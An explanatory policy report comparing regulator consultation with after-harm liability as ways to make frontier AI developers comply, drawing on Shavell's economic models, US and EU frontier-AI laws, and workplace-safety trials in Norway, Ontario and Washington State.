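# Regulator consultation and liability after harm: which gets frontier AI developers to comply?

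## What do consultation and liability mean, and how is each supposed to produce compliance?

Regulator consultation and liability are two ways a government can get companies to take care. In consultation, officials advise a company, read its plans or test its product before anything has gone wrong, and the company tells them what it is doing. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person, or sometimes a public authority, sues the company and a court can order it to pay or to change its conduct. Lawyers call action before the harm ex ante and action after it ex post. Both are familiar from factories, hospitals and banks, but how well either works on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a newer question.

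Regulation before harm and liability after it partly overlap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, notes that lawsuits compensate people after harm but also help prevent it, since a company that fears future sanctions has a reason to act now. The two approaches differ in who bears the initial burden. Developers bear the initial cost of ex ante duties, which apply before harm, and usually pass it on to customers. When the law relies on lawsuits, victims suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation, which may be slow and uncertain.

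### The frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They concede that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute, and legislators have since used computing power and revenue instead. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a foundation model. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law adds duties for "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026,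 uses the same two thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law.

A fair count of frontier AI developers in late 2026 is five, or perhaps fifteen on a generous definition. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracks five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 each used computing power equal to roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading companies, those five plus Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France.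 In a July 2025 statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models assumed that "about 5-15 providers" would fall under its duties.

A fixed computing threshold will not keep the number of companies covered by the law that small for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. One company can train several of these models, but the number of companies covered would still grow unless legislators raise the threshold.

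### What there is to comply with

Larch, an invented company, has trained a frontier model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Criminals would like to use it to break into computers, so Larch has built a filter to block requests for help with attacks. Its own testers still get past the filter in 4 out of 100 attempts, and staff disagree about whether that is good enough to release the model.

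Larch has three things to comply with, and none of them settles the argument. One is the law's specific rules. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. Such a rule is usually easy to check because the document is either on the website or not.

Companies also make voluntary commitments, which they can usually withdraw. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. It can be hard to hold companies to such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers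 and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

The last is the duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. It applies to AI developers without a law written specifically for AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) is the fullest short account of how American injury law applies to these companies. It stresses that a developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them. The drawback for Larch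 is that the duty sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable". A court would decide later whether 4 in 100 is reasonable, in a case about a particular injury.

These categories can overlap. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so the company's own promises become enforceable. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the code gives signatories a way to meet duties that bind them whether or not they sign.

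Compliance is also different from safety. Larch could publish its framework, follow it and keep all its promises, and an attacker could still be among the 4 in 100 who get through. It could also file an incident report a day late without hurting anybody. A study that counts violations can therefore give different results from one that counts injuries, even for the same policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat obeying the regulations as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a company to escape liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

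### Consultation

Consultation here means contact between a regulator and a company before harm occurs. The company discloses information and the regulator advises, reviews or tests, but the purpose is not to impose a penalty. Consultation takes four main forms.

- Advice on request. The company asks a question and officials answer it. Larch might ask whether a filter with a 4 per cent failure rate meets the standard the regulator has in mind.
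- Review of plans before approval. The company submits a design, a safety plan or a testing protocol, and officials comment while it can still change. Larch would send in its release plan, including the test results.
- Standing supervision. The same officials follow the same company for years, meet its managers and learn its systems, as supervisors do at large banks. They would know that Larch's previous filter had the same weakness.
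- Joint testing. The company gives officials access to the product and the two sides test it together or compare results. Government testers might get past Larch's filter with a method its own staff had never tried.

The law can require consultation. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider under the EU's AI Act must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets a condition for "systemic risk", and it can argue at the same time that the label does not fit. The purpose of this contact is to inform the Commission.

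Consultation could change what Larch does in three ways. The simplest is that the company learns what the regulator expects. Some firms break rules because they have misread them or do not know them, and a clear answer corrects that. Second, the regulator learns from the company. Anderljung and colleagues call this "visibility" and argue that officials who can see how companies develop models are better able to choose whom to regulate and with what tools. Third, a regulator that has seen several filters and knows which kind fails can send its few investigators to the companies that use it, and a company that knows this has more reason to fix the fault early.

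In Larch's case, the company would share the test results, and government testers would find another way around the filter. Officials would then say they expect a second layer of screening, and Larch would add one before release. The regulator would also know to ask the other developers about the same weakness.

Each step can fail. Larch may leave out the awkward test, or hear the advice and change nothing, since advice isn't binding. The officials may also give bad advice. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the companies to know much more than their regulators. The leaders of the EU code's drafting clearly shared this worry, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and pay well above normal government rates for technical talent. Officials who work closely with a company for years may also come to share its views, which is one path to capture, where a regulator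 serves the industry instead of the public.

### What consultation is not

Studies often mix consultation with three other things, and the mixture makes their results hard to read.

An inspection checks for breaches of a rule and can end in an order or a fine. An inspector may give useful advice, but the manager knows the inspector can also punish. If accidents fall afterwards, the advice, the threat or both could be the reason. Not every conversation with a regulator is consultation, either. For example, the EU's procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, give a model provider the chance to be heard in its own defence before the Commission takes a decision against it under the AI Act's penalty article.

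Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Licensing overlaps with the review of plans because officials usually discuss an application before they decide on it, but under licensing they can also refuse it. A study of a licensing scheme therefore measures the combined effect of the discussion and the power to refuse.

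Public comment happens earlier still, when a government invites views on what a draft rule should say. Consultation is about how one company should meet the rule. The EU code went through several rounds of public comment, with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

Much of the writing on AI that contrasts "regulation" with "liability" uses "regulation" to mean binding rules and penalties. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that, if forced to choose, they would probably take administrative regulation over injury lawsuits. By regulation they mean standards that officials monitor and enforce, so their preference doesn't imply that they would choose advice alone over lawsuits.

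### Liability

Liability is a legal duty, imposed through a lawsuit after harm, to pay for that harm or to obey a court order. Most of the law involved is tort law, the part of civil law that covers injuries people cause each other outside any contract. Each US state has its own tort law, most of it made by judges case by case.

Liability changes conduct because companies expect that they may have to pay for harm. Before releasing a product, a company estimates how likely a harm is, how likely the victims are to sue and win, and how much it would then owe. It has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves in expected payments. The economist Steven Shavell's analysis of when to rely on lawsuits starts from this calculation. The result depends on the type of liability.

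Negligence is liability for harm caused by taking less than reasonable care. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take such care. Courts look at earlier cases and expert opinion, and treat a breach of a safety statute or of the industry's own standards as strong evidence of carelessness. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, even if someone was hurt.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The law has traditionally reserved strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify one day, but they note that courts are reluctant to add to these activities and usually decline to apply strict liability once the dangerous object has left the maker's control.

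Product liability is a special body of law for makers of defective products. It mixes strict and negligence-like tests in proportions that vary by state, though people often describe it simply as strict. It applies only to "products". In 2024 the most common view was that software is not a product unless it is inside a physical object, although van der Merwe and colleagues saw a real possibility that some states' courts would classify AI systems as products.

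Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose Larch estimates a 2 per cent chance of a serious misuse that would cause $500 million in losses, an expected harm of $10 million. A better filter costs $4 million and halves the chance. Under strict liability, if every victim recovers in full, the filter saves Larch $5 million in expected payments, so Larch buys it. If victims recover only half their losses, the filter saves $2.5 million and Larch doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the result depends on what the courts would consider reasonable. If they would expect the better filter, buying it removes Larch's liability. That saves $10 million in expected payments, or $5 million if victims recover half, so Larch buys it either way. If the courts would accept the old filter, Larch owes nothing with either one, and liability gives it no reason to improve.

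Who sues also matters. In a private suit, the injured person or their family seeks compensation. The Future of Life Institute notes that such claims have multiplied against OpenAI, Google and others, with relatives alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides. A public authority can also sue over harm, and may want a court order more than money. But many public suits are over a broken rule and involve no victim. EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* reports that New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers for missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such a suit enforces a reporting rule, so it is closer to inspection than to liability for harm. California's SB 53 also requires reporting but "does not impose downstream liability", according to Latham & Watkins'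 *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

Now suppose Larch releases its model with the old filter. Eight months later, a criminal gets past the filter, uses the model to write a computer worm and shuts down a chain of clinics. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case. The clinics sue for negligence. They have to connect the worm to Larch's model, but they may never find out that an AI system was involved. Larch will reply that the criminal did the damage. That defence tends to work when the misuse was unforeseeable, which Larch's own test results make difficult to claim. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, some courts might reject the case, as some have refused to hold gun makers liable for foreseeable misuse. If the case survives, a jury decides whether 4 in 100 was good enough.

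For liability to make Larch comply, its lawyers would have had to foresee all this before the release and persuade the managers to pay for the better filter. They would have had few rulings to guide them, because a claim can take years to reach judgment and the parties settle the great majority of viable claims before a court rules. If Larch settles with the clinics, the next developer with a leaky filter will still have no ruling on how leaky a filter can be before its developer is liable.

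## When does economic theory favour acting before harm over suing after it?

Economic theory favours acting before harm when a company could not pay for the damage, when its victims are unlikely to sue, or when officials understand the risk better than the company does. It favours lawsuits when companies know their own risks best and expect to pay for any harm they cause. Larch knows more than any official about how its filter performs, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits, but the clinics may never sue because they may never trace the worm to Larch's model.

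Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He uses "regulation" to mean a standard that a firm must meet before it can operate, so he compares lawsuits with binding rules rather than with advice. His results are still relevant to consultation because they depend on who knows what, and companies and officials share information when they consult.

### Shavell's four determinants

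*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four things that should decide between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue it, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives examples of each and models most of them mathematically.

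People usually know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which favours liability. A man cutting down a tree in his backyard can judge better than any official whether it will hit his neighbour's garage, and he will use that knowledge if he expects to pay for the damage. But a regulator also knows about common dangers, such as driving fast through a school zone, and is more likely to have the medical or ecological expertise needed to assess others.

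Ability to pay matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can cost more than the responsible company is worth, and losses beyond that point make no difference to the company. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell acknowledges that liability insurance reduces the problem. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, object that the argument applies best to small firms, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance. That objection is weaker if the possible harm is also very large, because the firm's size matters relative to the harm.

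The chance of a lawsuit can be low even when the injury is serious. A person with lung cancer may not know whether to blame the workplace, medical X-rays or nothing in particular. Some harms take years to appear, and others are spread across so many people that no single victim would gain from suing.

Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator also has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell supposes that resolving a claim costs $200 on average, whether by settlement or trial. If the chance of an accident is 0.0003, the expected cost is 6 cents per firm (his footnote has 18 cents, but $200 × 0.0003 is 6 cents). Checking every firm would be cheaper only if it cost less than 6 cents per firm, though a regulator could save money by checking only some of them.

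Shavell suggests that societies already follow roughly this division, using lawsuits for everyday accidents and rules for health and environmental hazards. His claim is tentative and based on examples, and he notes that interest groups also influence the choice.

### The model

Shavell's model covers the first three determinants and leaves out administrative cost. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs between firms, and each firm knows its own h.

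The ideal level of care minimises the total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar.

Under liability, the firm considers only what it expects to pay. If q is the chance that someone sues and y is the firm's assets, it minimises:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the firm's assets, y. Suppose a firm with $60,000 in assets could cause $100,000 of harm and faces a 50 per cent chance of being sued. It behaves as though the harm were $30,000. Liability therefore produces too little care unless a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Firms that could cause more harm still take more care, but only until the harm reaches the value of their assets.

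The regulator can make every firm comply, whatever the firm's assets, but it knows only how harm is distributed across firms, not how much harm a particular firm would cause, so it has to set one standard for all. The best single standard requires the care that would be ideal for a firm of average risk. As a result, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

In Shavell's example, a firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each additional $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63 per cent. The harm h that a firm could cause is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. Ideal care is then 10 · ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. It ranges from $69.08 for a firm that could cause $10,000 of harm to $92.10 for one that could cause $100,000.

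The average harm is $55,000, which gives a single standard of $86.12. The safest firm has to spend $17 more than it should, which raises its total cost, including expected harm, from $79.08 to $87.94. The most dangerous firm spends $6 too little, which raises its total cost from $102.10 to $104.31. In this example, most of the waste comes from making safe firms take more care than they need to.

Shavell reports which policy does better under three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The average costs per firm follow from his formula.

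| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Single standard alone | Both together | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $94.62 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $94.62 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $94.62 |

With $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit, liability comes within about 11 cents of the ideal and clearly beats the single standard. With $60,000 of assets and a 50 per cent chance of suit, firms take so little care that the single standard does better by more than $3. Shavell says liability does better in the intermediate case, but the formula gives a near tie, with the standard about 5 cents cheaper.

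The result also depends on how much firms differ in the harm they could cause. If every firm could cause exactly $55,000 of harm, the $86.12 standard would be ideal for all of them, and liability could at best match it.

Higher damages can make up for a low chance of suit, but only while the firm can pay them. Suppose each firm has $60,000 in assets and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, and courts double damages. A firm that could cause $30,000 of harm would then face a 50 per cent chance of paying $60,000, and it would take ideal care. A firm that could cause $100,000 of harm would take no more care than before, because it already stood to lose all its assets if sued.

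### Using both

Shavell's main conclusion, repeated in the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), is that using both safety regulation and liability is generally better than choosing one. Under that combination, every firm must meet the standard and also pay for harm if someone sues.

The standard can then be lower than if the regulator worked alone. Dangerous firms will exceed it because they fear being sued, so the regulator can set it for the safer firms that would take too little care under liability alone. With $70,000 and 65 per cent, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $76. It affects only firms that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm, and $76 is the ideal level of care for the average firm in that group. With $80,000 and 90 per cent, the best standard is $70 and affects only a handful of the safest firms.

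Adding liability achieves nothing when the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. With $60,000 and 50 per cent, fear of a lawsuit would lead any firm to spend at most $80.06, which is less than the $86.12 standard, so no firm does more than the regulator requires. At the other extreme, if victims always sue and every firm can pay in full, liability alone produces ideal care and the standard is unnecessary.

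Combining the two saves little in this example. With $70,000 and 65 per cent, using both saves 8 cents per firm compared with the standard alone. With $80,000 and 90 per cent, it saves about a tenth of a cent compared with liability alone. The model leaves out administrative costs, and even a modest cost of running a second system could cancel these savings, so using both isn't automatically best. Shavell chose the numbers for illustration, and they can't be used to estimate the gains in a real industry.

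Shavell adds that real legal systems resemble his combined solution, since a firm that meets safety requirements can generally still be sued.

### Unclear standards

The model uses strict liability. A later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), explains that a negligence rule can also produce ideal care if courts set the right standard, victims always sue and firms can pay. Under those conditions, a firm that could cause $55,000 of harm would spend $86.12 on care, because spending less would make it liable and spending more would gain it nothing.

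A negligence rule leaves the firm with too much reason to engage in the activity. In this example, each round carries $10 of expected harm even with ideal care, and the victims bear it. A firm that earned $90 each time would carry on, although the full cost to society is $96. Strict liability would make the firm stop, because it would have to pay for the harm.

These results depend on the firm knowing what the court will consider reasonable, and Larch does not know this. The economists Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson studied this kind of uncertainty in 1990.

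A variation on Shavell's example shows why uncertainty about the court's standard can lead a firm to take too much or too little care. Suppose the firm that could cause $55,000 of harm knows only that the standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between about $81 and $91. It minimises its expected costs by spending about $88.50 on care, which is more than the ideal, because a few extra dollars greatly improve its chances in court. If the range is instead about $66 to $106, a few extra dollars improve its chances much less, and the cheapest choice falls to about $83.90, below the ideal.

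A regulator could correct the shortfall by requiring spending of $86.12, but this would correct the overspending only if courts also treated $86.12 as reasonable care. Schwartzstein and Shleifer place Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson among the researchers who asked how regulators can improve precautions when lawsuits alone produce too few.

### Courts that make mistakes

Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry instead that mistaken courts can drive safe firms out of business. In their model, a precaution makes accidents less likely at unsafe firms but makes no difference at safe ones. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took the precaution, but it may be wrong about whether the firm needed to.

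One of their examples is a drug company deciding whether to warn doctors about a side effect. To use invented figures, suppose a precaution costs $1 million, a dangerous drug has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident without it, and the court would correctly recognise the drug as dangerous 80 per cent of the time. The precaution is worth taking only if damages are at least $12.5 million, because 10 per cent of 80 per cent of $12.5 million is $1 million.

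Another company has a safe drug, with a 5 per cent chance of an accident whatever the company does. If courts wrongly call safe drugs dangerous 20 per cent of the time, it will pay $125,000 on average. It won't buy a useless $1 million precaution to avoid that. But if it would earn less than $125,000 from the drug, it will keep the drug off the market, even if the drug would be worth far more than that to patients.

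Lower damages would keep the safe drug on sale, but the maker of the dangerous drug would then skip its precaution. A regulator can ease this problem by classifying drugs before they go on sale and limiting the liability of companies whose drugs it considers safe. The regulator must be good enough at telling safe drugs from dangerous ones, though it can make some mistakes.

The argument also requires the activity to be worth more to the public than to the firm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that if firms captured the full value of their activity, strict liability with damages equal to the harm would lead to the ideal outcome, leaving no role for regulation. They also assume that every accident leads to a lawsuit and that firms can pay whatever the court awards, which sets aside the problems on which Shavell bases his case for regulation. Shavell worries that negligence liability leads to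 too much risky activity, while Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry that it leads to too little useful activity. Which concern matters more in a given industry depends on how much of the benefit and the remaining harm falls on people other than the firm.

Their model also applies to safe harbours, rules that shield a firm from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. If regulators never mistook an unsafe firm for a safe one, a firm they had cleared should face no liability. If they do make that mistake, the shield should still be complete when an unsafe firm's activity, without the precaution, brings more benefit than expected harm. When the expected harm is greater, compliance should reduce damages without removing them, which discourages some of the unsafe firms that the regulator wrongly cleared.

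Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a complete shield from liability might suit some very beneficial medicines but not cars or aeroplanes. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks injury claims against its maker, but decided in 2009 that approval of a drug does not. By the economists' test, the case for a complete shield is weak wherever a careless release could cause a catastrophe.

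### What a conversation would change

Neither Shavell's model nor Schwartzstein and Shleifer's includes any exchange in which officials and firms advise or question each other. Shavell comes closest in an extension where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't.

In the extension, harm has two parts. Only the firm knows the first, which is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second, which is the same for every firm and is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms facing liability have to act on their expectations about the second part. If it is actually $20,000, they underestimate the harm and take too little care.

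Shavell gives these firms $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit. When the regulator knows that the hidden part is $20,000, the best policy combines liability with a standard of $81. When it is $10,000, the standard falls to $70. When it is $0, firms are already more careful than they need to be, and the regulator should set no standard. Regulation alone does worse than liability alone in this example, even though the regulator has extra knowledge, because the regulator can't see how firms differ.

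In a footnote, Shavell assumes that the regulator doesn't tell firms what it knows, because technical information about risk can be hard to convey. Consultation is an attempt to convey that information, and his formula shows what would happen if the attempt succeeded.

Suppose a firm knows it could cause $30,000 of harm but doesn't know about a hidden part that adds another $20,000. Under liability it spends $81.89 on care, when the ideal is $85.17. If the regulator tells it about the extra $20,000, it raises its spending to $84.12, which closes about two thirds of the gap without any new rule. The rest remains because the firm still has a 10 per cent chance of not being sued. Without liability, a firm that cared only about its own costs would spend nothing on care, with or without the advice.

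Advice that makes a firm better informed can also make it less careful. If the regulator tells the firm that the hidden part is $0, the firm cuts its spending from $81.89 to $79.01, slightly below the ideal of $80.06.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer examined a related trade-off in an earlier working paper, *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009). In their model, courts have no information of their own and rely on a single official assessment of whether a firm is safe. Officials can reveal the assessment before the firm acts or keep it until a trial. A firm that hears early that it has been classed as unsafe knows it will lose in court, so smaller damages are enough to make it take the precaution. If the assessment wrongly clears 20 per cent of unsafe firms, early disclosure lowers the damages needed in the drug example from $12.5 million to $10 million, and safe firms have less to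 fear. But the unsafe firms that were wrongly cleared now know they are protected, and they skip the precaution. Schwartzstein and Shleifer left open when early disclosure does more good than harm.

Firms could also tell the regulator how much risk they pose. The regulator could then set a separate standard for each firm, which is more practical when there are only a few. In Shavell's base example, that would save up to $1.50 per firm compared with the single standard. But a firm has a reason to make itself look safe. If it could cause $100,000 of harm but persuaded the regulator that the figure was $10,000, its required spending would fall from $92.10 to $69.08. Liability can remove this incentive to lie, because a firm that was certain to be sued and able to pay would spend $92.10 whatever standard the regulator set.

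## Does advice from a regulator improve compliance?

In Shavell's model, telling a firm about a hidden risk makes it more careful only if it already expects to pay for harm. Researchers have tested advice on real employers, mostly in workplace safety, and the evidence that advice works on its own is weak. In a randomised trial in Norway, managers who received guidance from inspectors were no more likely to report improvements than managers who received none. Studies of employers who asked for advice show better results, but those employers might have improved anyway. Some evidence also suggests that advice helps when officials combine it with inspections.

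### The Norwegian home-care trial

Home-care nurses in Norway have a sickness absence rate of 11 per cent, almost twice the national average. They lift patients, work in awkward positions and deal with distressed people. Norwegian law requires their employers to assess and reduce these risks, and the Labour Inspection Authority enforces it. Researchers at Norway's National Institute of Occupational Health tested whether the authority's inspections or its advice had an effect.

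*Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a cluster-randomised trial in home-care services. The researchers randomly assigned whole municipalities because the people in a home-care service share managers and working conditions. The original plan split 132 municipalities equally between an inspection, a guidance workshop, an online risk-assessment tool, and a control group that received none of these.

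Three months before the visits were due to start, 28 municipalities withdrew. The researchers considered the remaining 104 too few for four groups, so they dropped the online tool group and randomly moved its 23 municipalities into the other three. In the end 96 took part, with 30 in the inspection group, 31 in the guidance group and 35 in the control group. The reallocation was random and happened before the researchers recruited any staff, so it probably didn't bias the comparison. The withdrawals are a bigger concern, because the municipalities that left may have differed from those that stayed.

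Inspectors gave three weeks' notice, visited the service's offices with a standard checklist based on the law, and explained how to comply. They visited 29 of the 30 municipalities and found breaches in 28, with an average of seven per municipality. All 28 received at least one formal order to correct a breach.

Each half-day workshop included managers and staff representatives from five to seven home-care services. They presented problems from their own workplaces, and two inspectors advised them on what the law required. This is close to consultation as defined here, but it was a single meeting, while aircraft makers, banks and nuclear operators deal with their supervisors for years.

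At least three months later, the researchers asked managers whether they had taken or were planning measures to improve the working environment. After an inspection, 97 per cent said yes (35 of 36 managers), compared with 78 per cent after a guidance workshop (28 of 36) and 81 per cent in the control group, which had no contact (42 of 52). The difference between inspection and no contact was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the difference between the workshop and no contact was not significant.

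Participants nevertheless rated inspections and workshops about equally useful, with average scores of 4.06 and 3.89 out of 5. That gap could easily be due to chance, as could the gap in how much they thought they had learned from each. A regulator relying on these ratings would have concluded that its workshops worked as well as its inspections.

The orders may explain much of the difference in what managers reported. Nearly every inspected service had a legal duty to fix something, so its manager would naturally plan to do so. But inspectors also told each service which rules it was breaking, whereas at the workshops they discussed problems the services had chosen to present. The trial can't separate the effect of a threatened penalty from the effect of this more specific information.

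The managers' answers have other weaknesses. The managers were describing their own conduct, and some may have wanted to give a good impression. Only 60 to 71 per cent of them replied, depending on the group. The question also differed slightly between groups. Managers in the inspection and guidance groups reported only measures taken or planned after the visit or workshop, while the control group had no such starting point, which could have raised its figure.

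The guidance result is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the managers' answers, ignoring that some worked in the same municipality, gives a range from about 20 percentage points below the control group to 14 points above it. The trial therefore provides no evidence that guidance worked, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

One result suggested such a benefit. Among managers who reported measures, 68 per cent of the guidance group said these included identifying hazards and assessing risks, compared with 48 per cent of the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. After inspections, the figure was 77 per cent, which was significantly higher than in the control group.

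### Sick leave and health

Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, found no clear sign that employees became healthier, as they might have if managers had really improved working conditions. They surveyed employees before the visits and workshops and again 6 and 12 months afterwards. They also obtained official sick-leave records for 1,202 employees for the following 18 months.

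Neither inspections nor workshops had a statistically significant effect on self-reported health. After adjusting for earlier sick leave, the researchers found that days of sick leave for muscle, joint and psychological problems were 11 per cent lower with inspections, and 2 per cent lower with workshops, than in the control group. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 50 per cent lower to 59 per cent higher for inspections, and from 46 per cent lower to 76 per cent higher for workshops.

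Only 42 per cent of employees answered the first survey, and 65 per cent of those later dropped out. The Covid-19 pandemic began within a year of the visits and workshops, putting more pressure on home-care staff and leaving managers less time to make changes. Even so, Garshol and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the same trial found no effect on a wide range of working conditions. If those conditions didn't change, there was little reason to expect employees' health to improve.

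Garshol and colleagues suggest that one visit or workshop may have been too little, and that the rules may have been too vague. An inspector can see that a guardrail is missing and tell the employer to install one. It is harder to say when a job has become too emotionally demanding, and the law sets no numerical limit. The standard for Larch's filter is similarly unclear, so officials might struggle to give Larch useful advice even if the company wanted to comply.

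### A randomised offer of advice in Ontario

A trial in Ontario, Canada, evaluated a programme that targeted manufacturers with poor injury records for either consultation or inspection (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012, *A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health*). The consultants came from health and safety associations, not from the government regulator.

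The researchers randomly assigned firms to be offered a consultation, to be a priority for inspection, or to receive neither through the programme. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 review by Dyreborg and colleagues, lists 600 firms in the consultation group and 934 in the control group. The consultations lasted three hours on average. Dyreborg and colleagues rated the study's quality as high.

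The Ontario trial found no effect from targeting these firms, while a randomised study in California found that inspections reduced injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (2012) gives a possible reason for the difference. Ontario's government had doubled the number of inspectors, and firms in the control group were much more likely than those in California to have been inspected recently. The trial therefore shows that a few hours of advice added little to a system with frequent inspections, not that advice would achieve nothing without them.

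### Consultation and inspection in Washington State

The results look more favourable in Washington State, where the same agency runs both inspections and consultations, which employers request. Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Injury Claims After Inspection* (2018) explains that a violation found during a consultation doesn't lead to a citation (a formal notice that can carry a fine), but the employer still has to correct it.

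The agency's researchers measure success by the number of workers' compensation claims, which are insurance claims that workers make after a work injury. This number measures injuries rather than compliance.

Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, combined visits from 1999 to 2008. Compared with claims at uninspected workplaces, claims that involved lost working time fell by 4 per cent after inspections, and claims other than those for muscle and joint disorders fell by 20 per cent after inspections with a citation.

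The finding on consultations was less certain. According to a 2014 summary from the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, businesses that received a consultation "also showed decreases" in claims. But in his conference summary of the study, Foley wrote only that similar results after consultations "may also exist".

Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, compares the change in claims rates from the year of a visit to the next year. He separates fixed sites, such as factories, from businesses whose work moves around, such as construction and transport. He adjusts the estimates for each business's size and previous claims.

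| Type of workplace and period | No visit | Inspection | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites, latest year | +0.6% | −27.5% | −31.9% |
| Fixed sites, five-year average | −1.2% | −21.8% | −21.3% |
| Fixed sites, average since 1999 | −2.8% | −15.2% | −12.6% |
| Other sites, latest year | +4.3% | −5.1% | −3.0% |
| Other sites, five-year average | −3.1% | −6.8% | +13.8% |
| Other sites, average since 1999 | −3.1% | −9.4% | +1.0% |

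At fixed sites, claims fell about as much after consultations as after inspections. In construction, transport and similar industries, workplaces that had consultations did no better over the longer periods than those that had no visit, and their five-year average was considerably worse, for reasons Foley doesn't know.

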